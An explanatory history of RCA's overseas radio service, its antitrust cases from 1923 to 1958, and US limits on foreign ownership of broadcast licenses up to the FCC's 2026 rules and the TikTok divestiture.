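In China the Navy supported Federal Telegraph, which had signed a contract with the Chinese government on January 8, 1921, for one trans-Pacific station and four to serve the interior. But earlier Chinese governments had made promises to British Marconi, the Japanese firm Mitsui, and the Great Northern Telegraph Company of Denmark. Great Northern claimed that its 1896 concession gave it a monopoly on all of China's external communications, by cable or radio. The British, Japanese and Danish governments protested against Federal's contract, and the State Department defended the contract as a matter of equal access to Chinese trade.

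Young proposed another consortium, this time with a Chinese chairman, in which RCA and Federal would form the American part. In December 1921 he suggested that if Washington disliked that plan, Federal could build the stations in China as long as RCA owned the American end of the circuit.

Hooper argued against both ideas when he briefed Elihu Root, an American delegate to the naval disarmament conference then meeting in Washington. He wanted Federal to have the Pacific, including the west coasts of both Americas, and RCA to have everything else. About a year earlier, he had told Young there was not enough international traffic for two American companies. He had changed his mind because Westinghouse had since joined RCA, which left Federal as the only possible competitor in long-distance radio.

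Young replied to the Navy on December 22 that competing American stations would be "in the interest of the foreigner and to the detriment of America." Most countries had a single radio operator, which could play two American companies off against each other to get better terms. He thought radio should compete with the cables, and that one company should run all of America's overseas radio.

The Navy replied that the government could divide the oceans among several companies for the time being. The companies would not compete for messages at first, but they would buy equipment separately and could move into one another's territory later, especially if radio replaced the cables. Hooper added in June 1922 that no foreign company could get a permanent license to communicate with the United States without Washington's approval, so the government could protect RCA from foreign competitors without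 giving it a monopoly. This was a good answer in principle, but Young had already complained that Congress had passed no law to keep foreign interests from building stations in the United States.

The dispute ended because Federal had neither the money nor the manufacturing capacity to carry out its contract, and investors were unlikely to buy the Chinese bonds meant to pay for the work. On September 8, 1922, RCA and Federal formed the Federal Telegraph Company of Delaware to build and run the stations. RCA owned 70 percent of the new company, and the American terminal would be an RCA station. The Navy had returned Federal's patents the year before to help it win this business, which RCA now controlled.

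Howeth writes that China's approval in July 1923 eliminated every other claimant to the traffic between China and the United States. Aitken says the new company joined a consortium with the British, French and Japanese. Both can be true, because the other partners agreed to leave the American traffic to Federal and handle traffic with Southeast Asia and Europe.

But Japanese opposition and delays by the Chinese authorities kept the stations from being built. In 1927 RCA settled for a station in the Philippines that relayed messages by radio to Hong Kong.

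### Short waves

Both sides in these arguments assumed that overseas radio needed enormous stations. RCA was building one, Radio Central, on a ten-square-mile site on Long Island. RCA planned to give it a twelve-spoked antenna and five alternators, which would handle traffic with South America, Italy and Poland and add capacity to France and Germany.

The alternators transmitted on very long waves, 14,000 meters at Carnarvon and 16,800 at Tuckerton. Such waves follow the earth's surface and lose energy to it, so they need great power to cross an ocean. They also need huge antennas. Engineers thought short waves would fade even sooner. Alexanderson compared short waves to ripples on a beach, which never travel far, and long waves to swells that may have crossed the ocean.

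This was wrong, because short waves can also travel upward until electrically charged layers of the atmosphere bend them back to earth, often thousands of miles away. They lose much less energy on this route. Henry Round of British Marconi had good results over long distances on 100 meters in 1920, but Aitken gives most of the credit to the American amateurs whose signals crossed the Atlantic in December 1921. The 1912 limit of 200 meters had left amateurs little but short waves to experiment with.

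RCA began testing short waves in Maine in 1923. The next year British Marconi transmitted on 32 meters from Poldhu, in Cornwall, and listeners in Montreal, Buenos Aires and Sydney received the signals well. Engineers were most surprised that short waves could cover such distances in daylight. Aitken writes that an amateur with a directional antenna and a good receiver could now do with one kilowatt what RCA and Marconi had been trying to do with 200.

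Vacuum tubes could produce such high frequencies more easily than alternators. Tubes were likely to replace the alternator anyway, but short waves also made the giant stations unnecessary. RCA had suspended further work on Radio Central by 1923.

General Electric built only 20 of the 200-kilowatt alternators. Twelve went to RCA, and two each to British Marconi, Sweden, Poland and Brazil. The Brazilian pair, shipped in 1924, came back as scrap three years later. The Swedish station at Grimeton still has a working one. British Marconi's order for 24 alternators had alarmed Hooper in 1919, but the company does not seem to have bought more than two. The technical lead that Hooper had promised Young in 1919 lasted perhaps five years.

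Short waves also weakened the case for a single American company. Alexanderson's limit of about a dozen first-class stations applied only to long waves. Short waves allowed many more stations and made each one much cheaper. RCA's foreign agreements were now a bigger obstacle to a competitor than the cost of transmitters.

### The plan to sell to ITT

By the late 1920s RCA's owners were ready to give up overseas radio. Radio Broadcast reported that the directors had voted to put it into a separate company as a step toward selling it to International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT) or Western Union. ITT, an American company run by the brothers Sosthenes and Hernand Behn, owned telephone systems abroad and a large group of cables. Western Union's president, Newcomb Carlton, admitted that he and Young had discussed a merger, according to Time.

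In March 1929 Young was in Europe with Thomas Lamont, a partner in the bank J. P. Morgan, negotiating a price of $100 million or more, according to *Rapid Control* (1929), a wire report in New Zealand's Evening Star. Time's *Radio into Talkies* reports a tentative deal with ITT at $100 million. That was more than 23 times the average annual revenue of the new subsidiary, RCA Communications, over the next four years.

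Section 17 of the Radio Act of 1927, often called the White Act, stood in the way because it prohibited mergers between radio companies and cable, telegraph or telephone companies if the result might "substantially lessen competition" (as quoted in Time), restrain commerce or create an unlawful monopoly. RCA hoped Congress would change the law, because Britain had just allowed its cable, telegraph and radio interests to merge.

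A sale to a cable company would also have removed much of the competition that Young had used to justify RCA's monopoly. Congress did not change the law, the sale fell through, and the Communications Act of 1934 kept the restriction.

ITT competed with RCA instead, through Mackay Radio. It had bought the Mackay companies in 1928, and they were used to challenging a larger rival. *Telecommunications* (Herring and Gross, 1936) describes how John Mackay and James Gordon Bennett laid two Atlantic cables in the nineteenth century and found that they needed Western Union, a rival cable operator, to collect and deliver messages on land. Mackay built up a second national telegraph network, Postal Telegraph, rather than depend on Western Union.

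In the late 1920s the Mackay group began competing with RCA in radio by taking over Federal Telegraph's stations on the Pacific coast. Hooper had earlier wanted to build Federal up for the same purpose. Mackay could offer customers cables, land lines and radio together, but it still needed foreign partners, and RCA already had agreements with many of the best. In 1936 the FCC refused to let Mackay open a circuit to Oslo, which RCA already served, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision two years later.

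### Whose interests RCA served

Aitken thinks RCA did most of what its founders asked, but he doubts that it changed very much. He argues that if General Electric had sold Marconi the 24 alternators, American Marconi could have equipped seven stations and its parent company five, and the world's radio network would have developed in much the same way. But an organization with less reason to listen to Washington would have made the decisions about the American part of the network.

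Michael Hogan's *Informal Entente* (1977) treats the radio agreements as part of a private system of cooperation between British and American business. This reading fits RCA's division of territory with British Marconi, and the support that British Marconi and the Foreign Office gave Young's plan for China. But "Anglo-American" is too narrow a label for the South American consortium, in which half the partners were French and German. The US Navy also fought the policy for years, so the agreements hardly reflected an understanding between the two governments.

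Daniel Headrick's *The Invisible Weapon* (1991) and Winkler's *Nexus* both treat communications as a source of national power. RCA added to that power. In 1914 the United States had no reliable commercial radio service to Europe, and by the end of 1920 it had circuits with four European countries. Sobel's *RCA* (1986) likewise calls RCA and ITT America's "chosen instruments" in world telecommunications. The Navy was less satisfied. In 1921 it told Young that security in wartime mattered most and that an international pool would compromise it.

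Susan Douglas's *Inventing American Broadcasting* (1987) puts more weight on how large corporations gained control of radio. The patent pool strongly supports this view, but the overseas service supports it less, because the service never made the owners much money. In October 1922, when RCA had not yet paid a dividend, Hooper told Young that its stockholders would surely give up part of their dividends for a patriotic cause, since most Americans were "charitable at heart provided they get a reasonable dividend."

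When the owners' interests conflicted with the Navy's wishes, the owners still usually prevailed, as they did over exclusive contracts and China. In 1929 the owners tried to sell the service, and only an act of Congress stopped them.

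## Broadcasting and the antitrust cases against RCA, 1922–1958

The companies that pooled their radio patents in 1920 and 1921 had telegrams, ships and telephone calls in mind. But a patent on the triode covered it in any use, and a home receiver for music needed much the same tubes and circuits as one for Morse code. When broadcasting became popular, the pool already controlled the patents on a product that none of its members had planned to sell in large numbers.

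Americans bought 100,000 receivers in 1922 and 550,000 in 1923, by the figures Howeth gives. RCA could not keep up with the demand.

### Sets without tubes

RCA accounted for only about 19 percent of receiver sales in 1923, and about 200 other companies shared the rest. They got around the tube patents by selling sets with empty sockets, and customers bought the tubes separately. RCA sold tubes as replacements and to amateurs, and several competitors also sold them once the Fleming patent expired.

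Seventeen of these manufacturers also had licenses for the feedback circuit from Edwin Armstrong, who had granted them before Westinghouse bought his patents. RCA could not sue them over feedback, so it argued that a set obviously meant for tubes infringed its tube patents even if it was sold without tubes. The Federal Trade Commission warned, in a passage that Radio Broadcast quoted, that a victory for RCA "will prevent all competition in the sale of complete sets."

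Howeth writes that RCA failed to control the market this way. But its lawsuits and refusal to license reputable manufacturers caused enough public resentment that Congress took notice.

### The Trade Commission's report and complaint

The House Committee on Merchant Marine and Fisheries, which had shelved the Navy's monopoly bill in 1919, took up the matter. On February 22, 1923, Representative Wallace White submitted the committee's report, *Radio patents* (White, 1923), on a resolution asking the Federal Trade Commission who owned the country's radio patents. The commission's answer, dated December 1, 1923 (Federal Trade Commission, 1924), described the patents, RCA's agreements with foreign operators, and how the companies made and sold equipment. It found that RCA had a virtual monopoly. The House had asked only for facts, so the commission's report had no legal effect.

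Early in 1924 the commission issued a complaint against eight companies: RCA, General Electric, AT&T, Western Electric, Westinghouse, International Radio Telegraph, United Fruit and United Fruit's subsidiary Wireless Specialty Apparatus. The complaint was based on the law against unfair competition, according to the news report *Monopoly in Radio Apparatus Charged*. Lamm, Radio Digest's Washington correspondent, wrote that the charges covered broadcasting and overseas communication as well as equipment.

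Time's *Radio Monopoly?* reported that the commission also alleged that the companies were trying to keep control of the industry after their existing patents ran out. This was more serious than a charge of being large, because the law then let a patent owner exclude competitors for only 17 years. General Electric's 25-year license agreement with RCA covered future patents, so patents on new inventions from its laboratories could replace those that expired.

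The commission could have ordered the companies to stop unfair practices, but it could not fine them. In 1928 it dismissed the complaint, according to Time.

AT&T, RCA's strongest rival in broadcasting, had been running its own stations and disputing RCA's rights under the 1920 agreement. In July 1926, while the government's monopoly complaint was still pending, the two companies settled the dispute with a revised agreement. AT&T left broadcasting and sold its New York station to RCA, which made the station the center of a new network, the National Broadcasting Company (NBC).

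### Licenses and the tube clause

In 1927 RCA began offering licenses more widely to set manufacturers. It charged 7.5 percent of the manufacturer's selling price, with a minimum of $100,000 a year. The minimum was hard on small firms, since any company with annual sales below about $1.3 million paid more than 7.5 percent. By 1930 RCA had licensed 34 set manufacturers and 14 tube manufacturers, according to Time.

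The 1927 licenses also required manufacturers to use RCA's tubes, so Howeth is too generous in calling the policy fair and saying RCA should have adopted it years earlier. RCA had some 4,000 patents by then, according to Time's *RPA v. RCA*, and few companies were in a position to refuse its terms. Five independent manufacturers sued RCA in the federal court at Wilmington, Delaware, with the support of a trade group, the Radio Protective Association.

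The case was much narrower than the Trade Commission's complaint. The manufacturers relied on the Clayton Act of 1914, which barred sellers from requiring customers to avoid competitors' goods if this might substantially lessen competition. They did not need to prove that the patent pool was illegal or that RCA's patents were invalid. RCA could not use a patent license to take away other companies' tube sales, though it could still charge for its patents.

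RCA's opponents attacked its methods instead of its patents. Radio Broadcast explained at the time that few people expected to overturn enough of RCA's many patents, and that nobody was spending large sums to invent tubes that avoided them.

The courts blocked RCA's tube clause in 1928, and in 1931 the Supreme Court declined to review the final ruling against the company. Other tube manufacturers could then compete for the licensees' business, but licensees still owed the royalty.

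The ruling also put RCA's stations at risk. Section 13 of the Radio Act of 1927 directed the Federal Radio Commission to refuse licenses to any company that a federal court had "finally adjudged guilty" of monopolizing radio communication through control of apparatus. RCA's opponents argued that the tube case met this condition. In June 1931 the commission rejected that argument by three votes to two. If one commissioner in the majority had switched sides, RCA would have lost its licenses for both broadcasting and overseas telegraphy, so it had good reason to avoid another court verdict.

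### The 1930 suit and the 1932 decree

In the spring of 1930 RCA roughly doubled its number of shares and gave the new ones to General Electric and Westinghouse in return for patent rights and the factories it needed to make its own sets. Time's *Deals in Radio* reports that this gave the two electrical companies a majority of RCA's stock. David Sarnoff, now RCA's president, called on President Hoover, presumably to discuss the deal, and Senator Clarence Dill of Washington demanded an inquiry.

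In May the Justice Department sued under the Sherman Act of 1890, the general law against monopolies and agreements that restrain trade. Unlike the tube case, this suit challenged the whole combination of companies. The government objected to the exclusive cross-licenses, which stopped the companies from competing in one another's fields, and to the stock ownership that tied them together. The defendants included RCA, General Electric, Westinghouse, AT&T, Western Electric, and General Motors and its radio subsidiary.

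The companies settled by consent decree on November 21, 1932, rather than face a long trial that they might lose, though *Time* reports that they insisted they had broken no law. The decree's text is in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *United States v. Radio Corporation of America et al* (1932). The court heard no evidence and made no finding of guilt, so Section 13 did not apply. The court dismissed the case against AT&T, Western Electric and the two General Motors companies the same day.

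The decree first separated RCA from its owners:

- Within three months, General Electric and Westinghouse each had to distribute about half of their RCA common stock to their own stockholders.
- They had three years to distribute or otherwise dispose of the rest, including their preferred stock. They could not knowingly sell more than 150,000 common shares to any one buyer.
- Until then they could not vote the stock themselves. RCA's executive committee could use their votes to elect directors and conduct ordinary business.
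- Their officers and employees had ten days to leave RCA's boards and committees. Owen Young and Westinghouse's Andrew Robertson could stay for up to five months.

With one small exception, an affiliate, G.E. Employees Securities Corporation, could keep up to 60,000 preferred shares. Another company, Torquay, sued in New York to stop the stock distribution. In December a federal judge there wrote that his court should not interfere with another federal court's decree, according to *United States v. Radio Corp.*

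The decree also ended the exclusive patent rights in eight agreements, from General Electric's 1919 license with RCA to a January 1930 agreement among RCA, General Electric and Westinghouse. It barred the companies from enforcing any clause in these agreements that kept a party out of a business or restricted how it used its own patents. Two of the eight were General Electric's agreements with AT&T. Although AT&T was out of the case, General Electric could no longer honor or enforce the exclusive rights in those agreements.

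RCA kept its patents and its nonexclusive rights to its former partners' patents. It also kept NBC, its overseas service and the factories it had acquired in 1930. The decree did not regulate royalties or require anyone to grant a license. The companies could still buy and sell patents and grant exclusive rights, unless they did so as part of a plan to restrain trade.

The court postponed for two and a half years the question of RCA's agreements with foreign companies and governments, so that the defendants could try to renegotiate them. The agreements included the exclusive ones that the Navy had complained about since 1920.

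EBSCO's *Antitrust Prosecution Forces RCA to Restructure* says the decree made it easier for new competitors to enter the market. The decree freed General Electric and Westinghouse to compete with RCA, but the other manufacturers still needed patent licenses. RCA also benefited, because it kept the factories it had paid for with shares, while General Electric and Westinghouse had to give up those shares.

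### Why RCA still controlled the licenses

After 1932 a manufacturer could in principle ask each of RCA's former partners for a license. But it still needed patents from several of them, and RCA could license their patents along with its own, so one contract with RCA was simpler than several negotiations. RCA also bought important patents from outside inventors and added them to the license, which made the license more useful and strengthened RCA's position.

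RCA sold these rights as a package, under standard contracts that charged the same percentage of a set's selling price however many of the patents the set used. A manufacturer that invented its own substitute for one RCA circuit therefore saved nothing unless it could avoid all the others too. The Justice Department later argued that this discouraged other companies from doing research.

RCA cut its original royalty rate of 7.5 percent to 5 percent in the early 1930s, and by 1957 the average on radios was about 2 percent, according to Time. RCA's magazine Radio Age listed the 1955 rates for commercial equipment as 2 percent for color television, 1.5 percent for most other apparatus, and 1 percent for apparatus made for the government. The 1932 decree may have influenced the cut to 5 percent, but it did not order any of these reductions.

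Even at low rates, the royalties brought in a great deal of money because the industry had grown. Sales of radio and television receivers rose from $54.4 million in 1932 to $1.47 billion in 1953, by RCA's figures. Federal prosecutors later estimated RCA's royalty income from 1952 to 1956 at $96 million, or about $19 million a year.

RCA cited the industry's growth since 1932 as evidence that its licensing had done no harm. But 1932 was near the bottom of the Depression, and almost nobody owned a television set, so sales would probably have grown a great deal under any reasonable system. The figures do not show whether the industry would have grown faster if manufacturers had been free not to buy the package. RCA's better argument was that it would license any of its patents to its competitors, and that in 1951 it had spent more on research than it collected in royalties.

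In 1942 the Justice Department asked the court to cancel the consent decrees because it no longer thought they served the public interest. Judge Albert Maris refused in *United States v. Radio Corporation of America* (1942). He reasoned that the attorney general had accepted less in 1932 than the government had asked for, and that the bargain bound the government even if it was a bad one. Quoting the Supreme Court, he wrote that the attorney general's authority "includes the power to make erroneous decisions as well as correct ones."

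The government had conceded that it would lose if the decrees gave the defendants a benefit. Maris found that they did, because the companies could use them to block a second suit over the same issues. He added that a court could modify the decrees if circumstances changed, but only in keeping with their original purpose. The Supreme Court dismissed the appeal, according to a citation in *United States v. Radio Corporation of America*, from the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware.

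The 1932 decree had therefore ended the exclusive rights but also made it harder for the government to attack what remained of the pool.

### The 1958 decree

On November 19, 1954, the Justice Department filed a new civil suit in New York, again under the Sherman Act. Time reports that the suit targeted RCA's package licenses, which covered some 10,000 patents. This time the department did not accuse RCA of monopolizing the manufacture of radio and television sets. Targeting the licenses probably also helped the government avoid repeating the 1930 case.

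RCA's position weakened before the suit reached trial. In January 1956 AT&T settled its own antitrust case and agreed to license royalty-free its patents covered by the agreement with RCA, General Electric and Westinghouse, according to Broadcasting Telecasting. Manufacturers no longer had to pay anyone for that part of the old pool.

The television manufacturer Zenith had meanwhile been fighting RCA for 11 years. According to Judge Leahy's summary, Zenith claimed that the pooled patents were invalid and that the companies had made them unenforceable by misusing them. It also sought $61.7 million in damages. In 1957 Zenith settled for $10 million, which Time called the largest antitrust recovery in history. RCA then negotiated new agreements with most of its other licensees and dropped the royalties on black-and-white television.

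On February 21, 1958, a federal grand jury in New York indicted RCA on four criminal counts, according to the trade newsletter Television Digest (1958). The newsletter reported that the indictment alleged an understanding between RCA and General Electric, Westinghouse and AT&T not to license its patents in ways that would hurt its licensing business. The indictment also alleged that RCA and foreign companies had agreed not to export radio equipment into each other's home territories. If the second allegation was true, RCA was still dividing up foreign markets more than 25 years after the first decree postponed the issue.

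In October RCA pleaded no contest and was liable for fines of $25,000 on each count. The total of $100,000 was less than two days' worth of the royalties it had been collecting before the Zenith settlement. The civil suit ended with a second consent decree on October 28, and Television Digest printed the full text. It applied to radio, television, radar and similar equipment, but not to public telephone or telegraph services. Its main provisions were:

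- RCA had to license its existing American patents free of charge for the rest of their terms. The Justice Department estimated that this covered about 12,000 patents and patent rights.
- RCA had to put 100 color television patents into a separate pool. Any manufacturer could use them for free if it contributed its own color patents. A company with no color patents could also join, and one that stayed out could pay RCA a reasonable royalty.
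- RCA had to license the patents it received over the next ten years at reasonable royalties. If the two sides could not agree on a rate, the court would decide.
- Manufacturers could choose individual patents and deduct unpatented parts, such as cabinets, before calculating the royalty.
- For ten years RCA could not buy patents from outside inventors without showing the court that it was unable to get an ordinary license on reasonable terms. It also needed the court's approval for any new exclusive licenses or rights to sublicense other companies' patents.

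The 1932 decree stopped the former partners from keeping one another out of the radio business, but it let RCA collect royalties from everyone else. The 1958 decree made most of the existing patents royalty-free and limited RCA's ability to assemble another collection.

Time reported that RCA's legal vice president, Robert Werner, nevertheless called the decree "a good settlement." RCA had already given up most of the income at stake, but the decree went further than its recent agreements with manufacturers, which had lasted only five years and had not included free color patents.

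Licensees told Television Digest that the decree would make little immediate difference to them. One expected patent attorneys to benefit most. RCA's package license had cost manufacturers money but also saved them some trouble. Television Digest also wrote that manufacturers might now pay more in fees, because each owner of a new patent would look for its own licensees instead of selling the patent to RCA.

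The longer-term effects are harder to trace. *When the Corporation Almost Displaced the Entrepreneur* (Graham, 2017) draws on a study inside RCA that began in 1976. Graham found that RCA tended to choose technologies for their potential patent income rather than for what customers wanted, and that this contributed to the failure of its VideoDisc player. RCA evidently still relied on patents after the 1958 decree. The decree may even have encouraged RCA to seek royalties abroad, because foreign manufacturers did not get free use of its foreign patents. Graham mentions RCA's aggressive licensing of advanced technology to Japanese companies but does not measure how much of it resulted from the decree.

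The 1932 decree remained in force until October 1, 1985, when Judge Latchum's *Order Terminating Consent Decree* (1985) ended it at RCA's request. The decree had barred General Electric from owning RCA stock without the court's permission. Within months of the termination, General Electric took over RCA, and the Justice Department did not oppose the takeover.

### The defense that the government had asked for it

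RCA and its partners answered these charges partly by pointing to RCA's origins. General Electric's president, Gerard Swope, replied to the Trade Commission's 1924 complaint that his company "was induced to take the lead" in freeing American radio from foreign control, according to *A Short History of Radio*. RCA wrote that year of the "urgent call of Government officials." It used nearly the same words in its 1955 answer to the Justice Department, and its 1958 statement on the settlement mentioned the Navy's request again, as Television Digest shows.

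This was a basically true account of RCA's founding, and the Navy had also encouraged the patent agreement of 1920. But the Navy had not asked for exclusive licenses, a fixed division of RCA's orders, or a rule that licensees must buy RCA's tubes. Hooper had objected to RCA's monopoly on equipment long before the Trade Commission did.

The defense did not prevent the Trade Commission's complaint or the Justice Department's three cases. It may have helped RCA negotiate, though there is no direct evidence of this. No court ruled on it in these cases, because the commission dropped its complaint and RCA never went to trial against the Justice Department.

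A defense based on the Navy's approval would probably have failed in court. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court held that officials' approval did not protect companies from the Sherman Act unless they had obtained it in the way Congress required. RCA did not even have a signed agreement with the Navy.

The federal charter that General Electric originally wanted could have given RCA real legal protection, because it would have come from Congress. But it was meant for long-distance radio, so it probably would not have covered sales of home receivers.

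## Limits on foreign ownership of radio, 1917 to 2026

In 1919, RCA limited foreigners to 20 percent of its votes, although no law required it to. Congress wrote the same limit into law in 1927, and it still applies to American broadcasters.

### From the 1917 bill to the Radio Act of 1927

Before the war, US law put almost no limits on foreign ownership of radio companies. The Radio Act of 1912 restricted licenses to citizens and to companies incorporated in the United States or Puerto Rico. American Marconi qualified because it was incorporated in the United States, even though foreigners held about two-thirds of its stock.

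H.R. 19350, the bill that the House committee considered in January 1917, would have capped foreign ownership of an operating company's stock and barred foreign officers. Nally objected to nearly everything else in the draft, but he ignored this clause because, Howeth writes, he did not want to reveal how much of American Marconi foreigners owned. When the US Shipping Board demanded an affidavit that Americans owned more than half of the company's stock, American Marconi could not provide one. A 20 percent cap would have forced it to find American buyers for nearly half its shares.

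The bill died in committee. RCA's 20 percent limit matched the one in the Navy's unsigned draft agreement with General Electric, but Howeth does not explain the figure.

Section 12 of the *United States Radio Act of 1927* applied the one-fifth limit to every private station. It denied licenses to foreigners, foreign governments, foreign companies, and any American company that had a foreign officer or director or of which "more than one-fifth of the capital stock may be voted by ..." Like RCA's rule, the Act's stock limit covered only votes, so a company could still sell foreigners more than one-fifth of its stock if the extra shares carried no vote.

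### The parent-company test of 1934

Section 12 counted only the stockholders of the company that held the license. If a British firm owned a Delaware holding company that owned an American station, the station's only stockholder would be an American corporation. The Act also covered "representatives" of aliens, so the government could have argued that the holding company was one, but it would have had to persuade a court.

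Section 310 of the Communications Act of 1934 closed this gap. It kept the one-fifth limit for the licensee but now counted stock that foreigners owned of record or voted. It also added a looser test for any company that controlled the licensee. The new Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could refuse or revoke the license if foreigners held more than a quarter of the parent's stock, if they made up more than a quarter of its directors, or if any of its officers was foreign. But the FCC first had to find that refusing or revoking the license would serve the public interest.

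An example shows how the two stock limits work. A station company has 1,000 shares, of which a foreign investor owns 100 and an American holding company owns 900. The investor also owns 30 percent of the holding company, and Americans own the rest.

- **Direct limit:** the investor owns 100 of the station's 1,000 shares, or 10 percent. The limit is 20 percent, so the station passes.
- **Parent-company test:** the investor owns 30 percent of the holding company. The threshold is 25 percent, so the station fails, and the FCC can refuse the license.

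The investor's total economic interest in the station is 37 percent, made up of the 10 percent it owns directly and 27 percent through the holding company (30 percent of 90 percent). Under the 1927 Act, only the 10 percent would have counted. If the investor cut its stake in the holding company to exactly 25 percent, the station would pass both tests, because the law does not add the two stakes together. The investor would still have an economic interest of 32.5 percent.

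Parent companies were probably treated more loosely partly because of ITT. It was an American company, but it ran telephone systems abroad, had foreign directors and controlled Mackay Radio through subsidiaries. A complete ban on foreign directors would have been awkward for ITT, and the public-interest clause let the FCC make exceptions.

### Hooper's argument and the objections

Hooper, by then director of naval communications, urged Congress to extend the limits to holding companies. He repeated his 1919 case against foreign control of communications and warned of espionage and propaganda by foreign-owned radio stations. Britain's wartime censorship of the cables was evidence for his case, but nobody had publicly proved the suspicions about Sayville.

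As broadcasting grew, propaganda became the more prominent worry. In 2013 the FCC described the limits as a way to "thwart the airing of foreign propaganda on broadcast stations," a passage it cites in *Protecting Our Communications Networks by Promoting Transparency Regarding Foreign Adversary Control* (2026). Limits on stock ownership cannot fully prevent propaganda, because a foreign government can pay an American-owned station to carry its programs. The FCC addressed that problem separately in 2021 by requiring stations to disclose such sponsorship.

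Legal scholars, including J. Gregory Sidak in *Foreign Investment in American Telecommunications* (1997), later criticized the limits. One objection was that the President's emergency powers already met the danger. The 1927 Act had widened those powers, letting the President close or take over a station during a war, a "threat of war" or a national emergency, or to preserve American neutrality. This settled in the government's favor the question Griggs had raised in 1914. The Communications Act kept a similar power.

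The Navy's takeover of American Marconi's stations in 1917 supports the scholars' argument, since foreign stockholders could not stop it. But emergency powers are less useful against spying in peacetime, when the government may not know anything is wrong. Taking over a station also does nothing about messages its owner has already copied. The ownership limits also offer little protection against spying, since a spy can be an American citizen who owns no stock.

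The other objection was that the limits had become a trade barrier. They applied to investors from friendly countries as well as hostile ones, made it harder for American companies to raise capital, and gave other governments an excuse to keep American firms out.

The FCC's conduct supports this. In 1995 it began to consider whether a foreign investor's home market was open to American companies before approving a large stake in a telephone carrier's parent company. That test is reasonable in a trade negotiation but has little to do with whether the investor is a security risk. In 1997, after a World Trade Organization agreement on telecommunications, the FCC largely dropped it for investors from member countries.

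### Case-by-case approval

Congress has loosened the limits but not repealed them. They now cover broadcast, common carrier and certain aeronautical licenses. (A common carrier is a company, such as a telephone operator, that offers its service to the public generally.) The Telecommunications Act of 1996 removed the restrictions on foreign officers and directors, for both licensees and their parents, but kept the limits on stock ownership. *License ownership restrictions*, in the U.S. Code, still limits direct foreign ownership to one-fifth of a licensee's stock.

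The FCC had long been willing to let foreigners own more than 25 percent of a telephone carrier's parent company, but it was much stricter with broadcasters. In 2013 it announced that it would also consider broadcasters' requests to exceed 25 percent case by case. In 2017 it allowed an Australian couple to own 100 percent of a group of radio stations in Alaska and Texas.

A company that wants to exceed the limit petitions the FCC for a declaratory ruling, a formal decision that permits the higher foreign stake (Akin, *New FCC Rules Codify Foreign Ownership Requirements for Section 310(b) Licensees*, 2026). For broadcasters, this works only for stakes in a parent company, because the 20 percent direct limit has no public-interest clause. A foreigner can therefore own all of a station through an American holding company if the FCC approves, but cannot directly own more than 20 percent of it.

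In January 2026 the FCC updated the procedure, largely adopting proposals from the previous April, according to Latham & Watkins' *FCC Streamlines Foreign Ownership Rules and Codifies Existing Practices*. The rules took effect on May 11 and appear in the FCC's *Review of Foreign Ownership Policies* (2026). Most of them put existing practice into writing.

One rule defines the parent as the first American company above the licensee in the ownership chain that controls the licensee and does not itself hold a license of this kind. Some applicants had been choosing a company higher up, where foreign money first came in directly. The choice matters because the FCC calculates every foreign stake from the parent.

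Partnerships complicate the calculation. Suppose a partnership owns 30 percent of the parent, and a foreign investor has put up 5 percent of the partnership's money. If the partnership agreement keeps the investor out of the relevant business decisions, the FCC treats the investor's voting interest as equal to its equity interest, 5 percent of 30 percent, or 1.5 percent. Otherwise, the FCC treats the investor as holding the partnership's whole 30 percent vote. The FCC uses this voting figure to decide which investors need its specific approval, but it does not treat even a figure of 50 percent or more as proof that the investor actually controls the parent.

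Private companies also gained a way to correct accidental violations, which only public companies had before. If a licensee's foreign ownership rises because of changes it could not control or reasonably foresee, it can now file a petition and normally expect no penalty. This concession is sensible because an investment fund several levels up the ownership chain can change hands without the station knowing.

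### Foreign adversaries

On the same day, January 29, 2026, the FCC adopted a second set of rules, which depend on the investor's country. The old limits are the same for a British pension fund and a Chinese state company. The new rules concern "foreign adversaries," six governments or persons on a Commerce Department list that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

These rules require disclosure but set no new cap on foreign ownership. They cover companies that a foreign adversary owns, controls or can direct, and companies subject to its jurisdiction. A stake of 10 percent or more, in votes or equity, is enough for a company to be covered. A company that thinks such a stake gives its holder no real power must still report it and prove this by "clear and convincing evidence."

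A company's filing requirements depend on its type of license. Mondaq's *FCC Finalizes Broad Foreign Adversary Control Reporting Rules for FCC Regulatees* describes three groups. Companies in the first must state whether they are under foreign-adversary control, those in the second file only if they are, and those in the third are generally exempt initially. Companies that report such control must also disclose every interest of 5 percent or more. The rules took effect on June 9, 2026, although the filing deadlines were still unsettled that April, according to *FCC Foreign Adversary Control Order Takes Effect June 9* (2026).

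The 10 percent threshold was a compromise between the 50 percent sought by the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, and the 5 percent sought by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank. The FCC argued that a shareholder can have real influence without a majority. But it rejected the security company SentinelOne's request that it also cover commercial dependence, such as reliance on a foreign supplier. It reasoned that every major global company is subject to some influence from the Chinese government, so a test that broad would not pick out the dangerous ones.

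The FCC has used stronger measures than disclosure against some companies. In 2021 and 2022 it revoked the authority of several Chinese-controlled carriers, including China Telecom's American subsidiary, to provide telephone service in the United States. In August 2025 it adopted a presumption against giving foreign adversaries licenses to land undersea cables.

### The TikTok divestiture

Congress used a 20 percent threshold again in April 2024, in a law aimed at the video app TikTok and its Chinese parent, ByteDance. In *Protecting Americans From Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*, a House speech supporting the bill, Pallone (2024) pointed to the country's long history of restrictions on television and radio.

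The law, printed in full in the U.S. Code, made it illegal for app stores and hosting companies to carry TikTok unless ByteDance gave up control. The maximum penalty was $5,000 per American user, or $850 billion for 170 million users, so no app store could afford the risk.

The President decided whether a sale met the two conditions for a "qualified divestiture." First, the app could no longer be under a foreign adversary's control. The law counted a company as controlled if people or firms from adversary countries together owned "at least a 20 percent stake." Second, the sale had to rule out any "operational relationship" between the American business and ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm that recommends videos.

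The ban was due to begin on January 19, 2025, and the law allowed one extension of up to 90 days. President Trump instead delayed enforcement repeatedly, and the deal closed on January 22, 2026. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent of the new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX took 15 percent each, according to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*.

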